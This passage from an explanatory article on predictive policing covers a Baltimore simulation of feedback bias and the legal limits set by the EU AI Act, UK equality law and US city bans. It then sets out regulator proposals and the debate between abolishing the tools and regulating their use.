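They then used a regression to find which assumptions mattered most. The share of crime that police learned about outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in the results, while the share inside explained 5%. The system stayed fairer when police learned about more of the crime outside the hot spots. This suggests that a force should keep some patrols away from flagged cells, or make it easier for people outside those cells to report crime.

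The 69% partly reflects the ranges used in the simulation. The share outside hot spots varied from 20% to 50%, but the share inside varied only from 80% to 100%, so the share outside could affect the result more. Real officers also find far less than 80% of the crime around them. The simulation is more useful for showing which assumptions to check than for estimating how unfair a real system would become.

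Semsar and colleagues recommend that Baltimore run such tests before using any system, and they name neighbourhoods that might wrongly look dangerous. They also acknowledge that their simulation doesn't account for officers who may look harder for crime in a place because the software has flagged it. A city would have to measure that effect after the system is running.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime are exempt. The ban doesn't cover forecasts for grid cells, because they don't concern a particular person. A map that marked a street because of who lives there would be harder to classify. The Act also requires impact assessments and human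 oversight for a list of high-risk police systems, but these too are mostly systems that assess people. Jorgensen and colleagues note criticism that the Act's exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to permit much of what it appears to restrict.

Older European laws have a similar gap. In a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers discrimination law and data protection law the main defences against biased AI. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so it may hardly apply to a count of burglaries in a square. Discrimination law applies to police decisions about where to patrol, but Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people often cannot tell whether an opaque system has discriminated against them. The study recommends separate rules for each sector.

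In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including the police, to consider how their decisions affect people of different races. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The same reasoning could oblige a force to test a crime map for bias, though the duty does not require any particular result. The national register of public-sector algorithms would help outsiders to check such maps, but police forces do not have to use it.

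In the United States, the Fourth Amendment requires officers to have "reasonable suspicion" before they stop someone. Joh expects this rule to do little to limit the use of forecasts, because courts let officers combine many kinds of information and will probably treat a forecast as one more. Some cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz's 2020 ban allows an exception if the council finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that it will not perpetuate bias. New Orleans adopted a ban later that year, and Oakland followed. The New Orleans ban was part of a surveillance ordinance that the city loosened in 2022.

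### Proposals for a regulator

*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for binding rules on the data that police can use, independent tests before and during use, a named person responsible for each decision, and a regulator to enforce these requirements. It also calls for a right to know about and challenge decisions that relied on AI. That right would be more useful to a suspect with a risk score than to the residents of a flagged street, who may never have a specific decision to challenge.

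At the American workshop, Renée Cummings suggested a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Rashida Richardson, one of the researchers behind the "dirty data" study, wanted federal grants to require public evaluations before and after a force adopts a tool. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles wanted contracts to guarantee access for outside auditors, invited or not.

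A regulator modelled on the drug agency would need a measure of success that does not come from the police. Drug trials can be judged by deaths and recoveries, but trials of patrol software are usually judged by the number of crimes the police record. The regulator would have to pay for victim surveys in the test areas or obtain hospital data, which would make each approval slow and expensive.

### Abolition or regulated use

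At the workshop, Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers made the case for abolishing forecasting tools. The association considers racism, over-policing and mass incarceration structural problems that no such tool can solve, and it objects that the tools take money from social services and community safety projects. Musa quoted the researcher Ben Green, who argues that unless cities change what the police are for, even the fairest algorithm is likely to make outcomes more discriminatory. On this view, a more accurate reporting rate or a fairness penalty only makes a harmful institution more efficient. Because police still use the tools, the association also wants federal funding to depend on strict validation and disclosure.

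Supporters of regulated use reply that software can be easier to correct than people. Wheeler, in *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, argues that we can adjust algorithms to meet our objectives once we have defined exactly what we mean by fair. A force can write a limit on minority stops into its policy and check each day's patrol list against it, which it cannot easily do with a sergeant's judgement.

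Their other argument is that patrol choices made without software rest on the same records. An analyst's map uses the same reports and arrests, and officers' own knowledge of an area comes partly from where they have patrolled. The evidence mostly supports this. In the Los Angeles trial, the ethnic mix of arrests was almost the same whether officers used the software's map or an analyst's, and ordinary KDE maps also produced feedback in the Baltimore simulation. The argument works against anyone who expects a ban on software to make patrols fair, but not against Musa, who wants fewer patrols and more spending on other things. And if the software's results are so close to an analyst's, a force has little reason to buy a commercial product whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.
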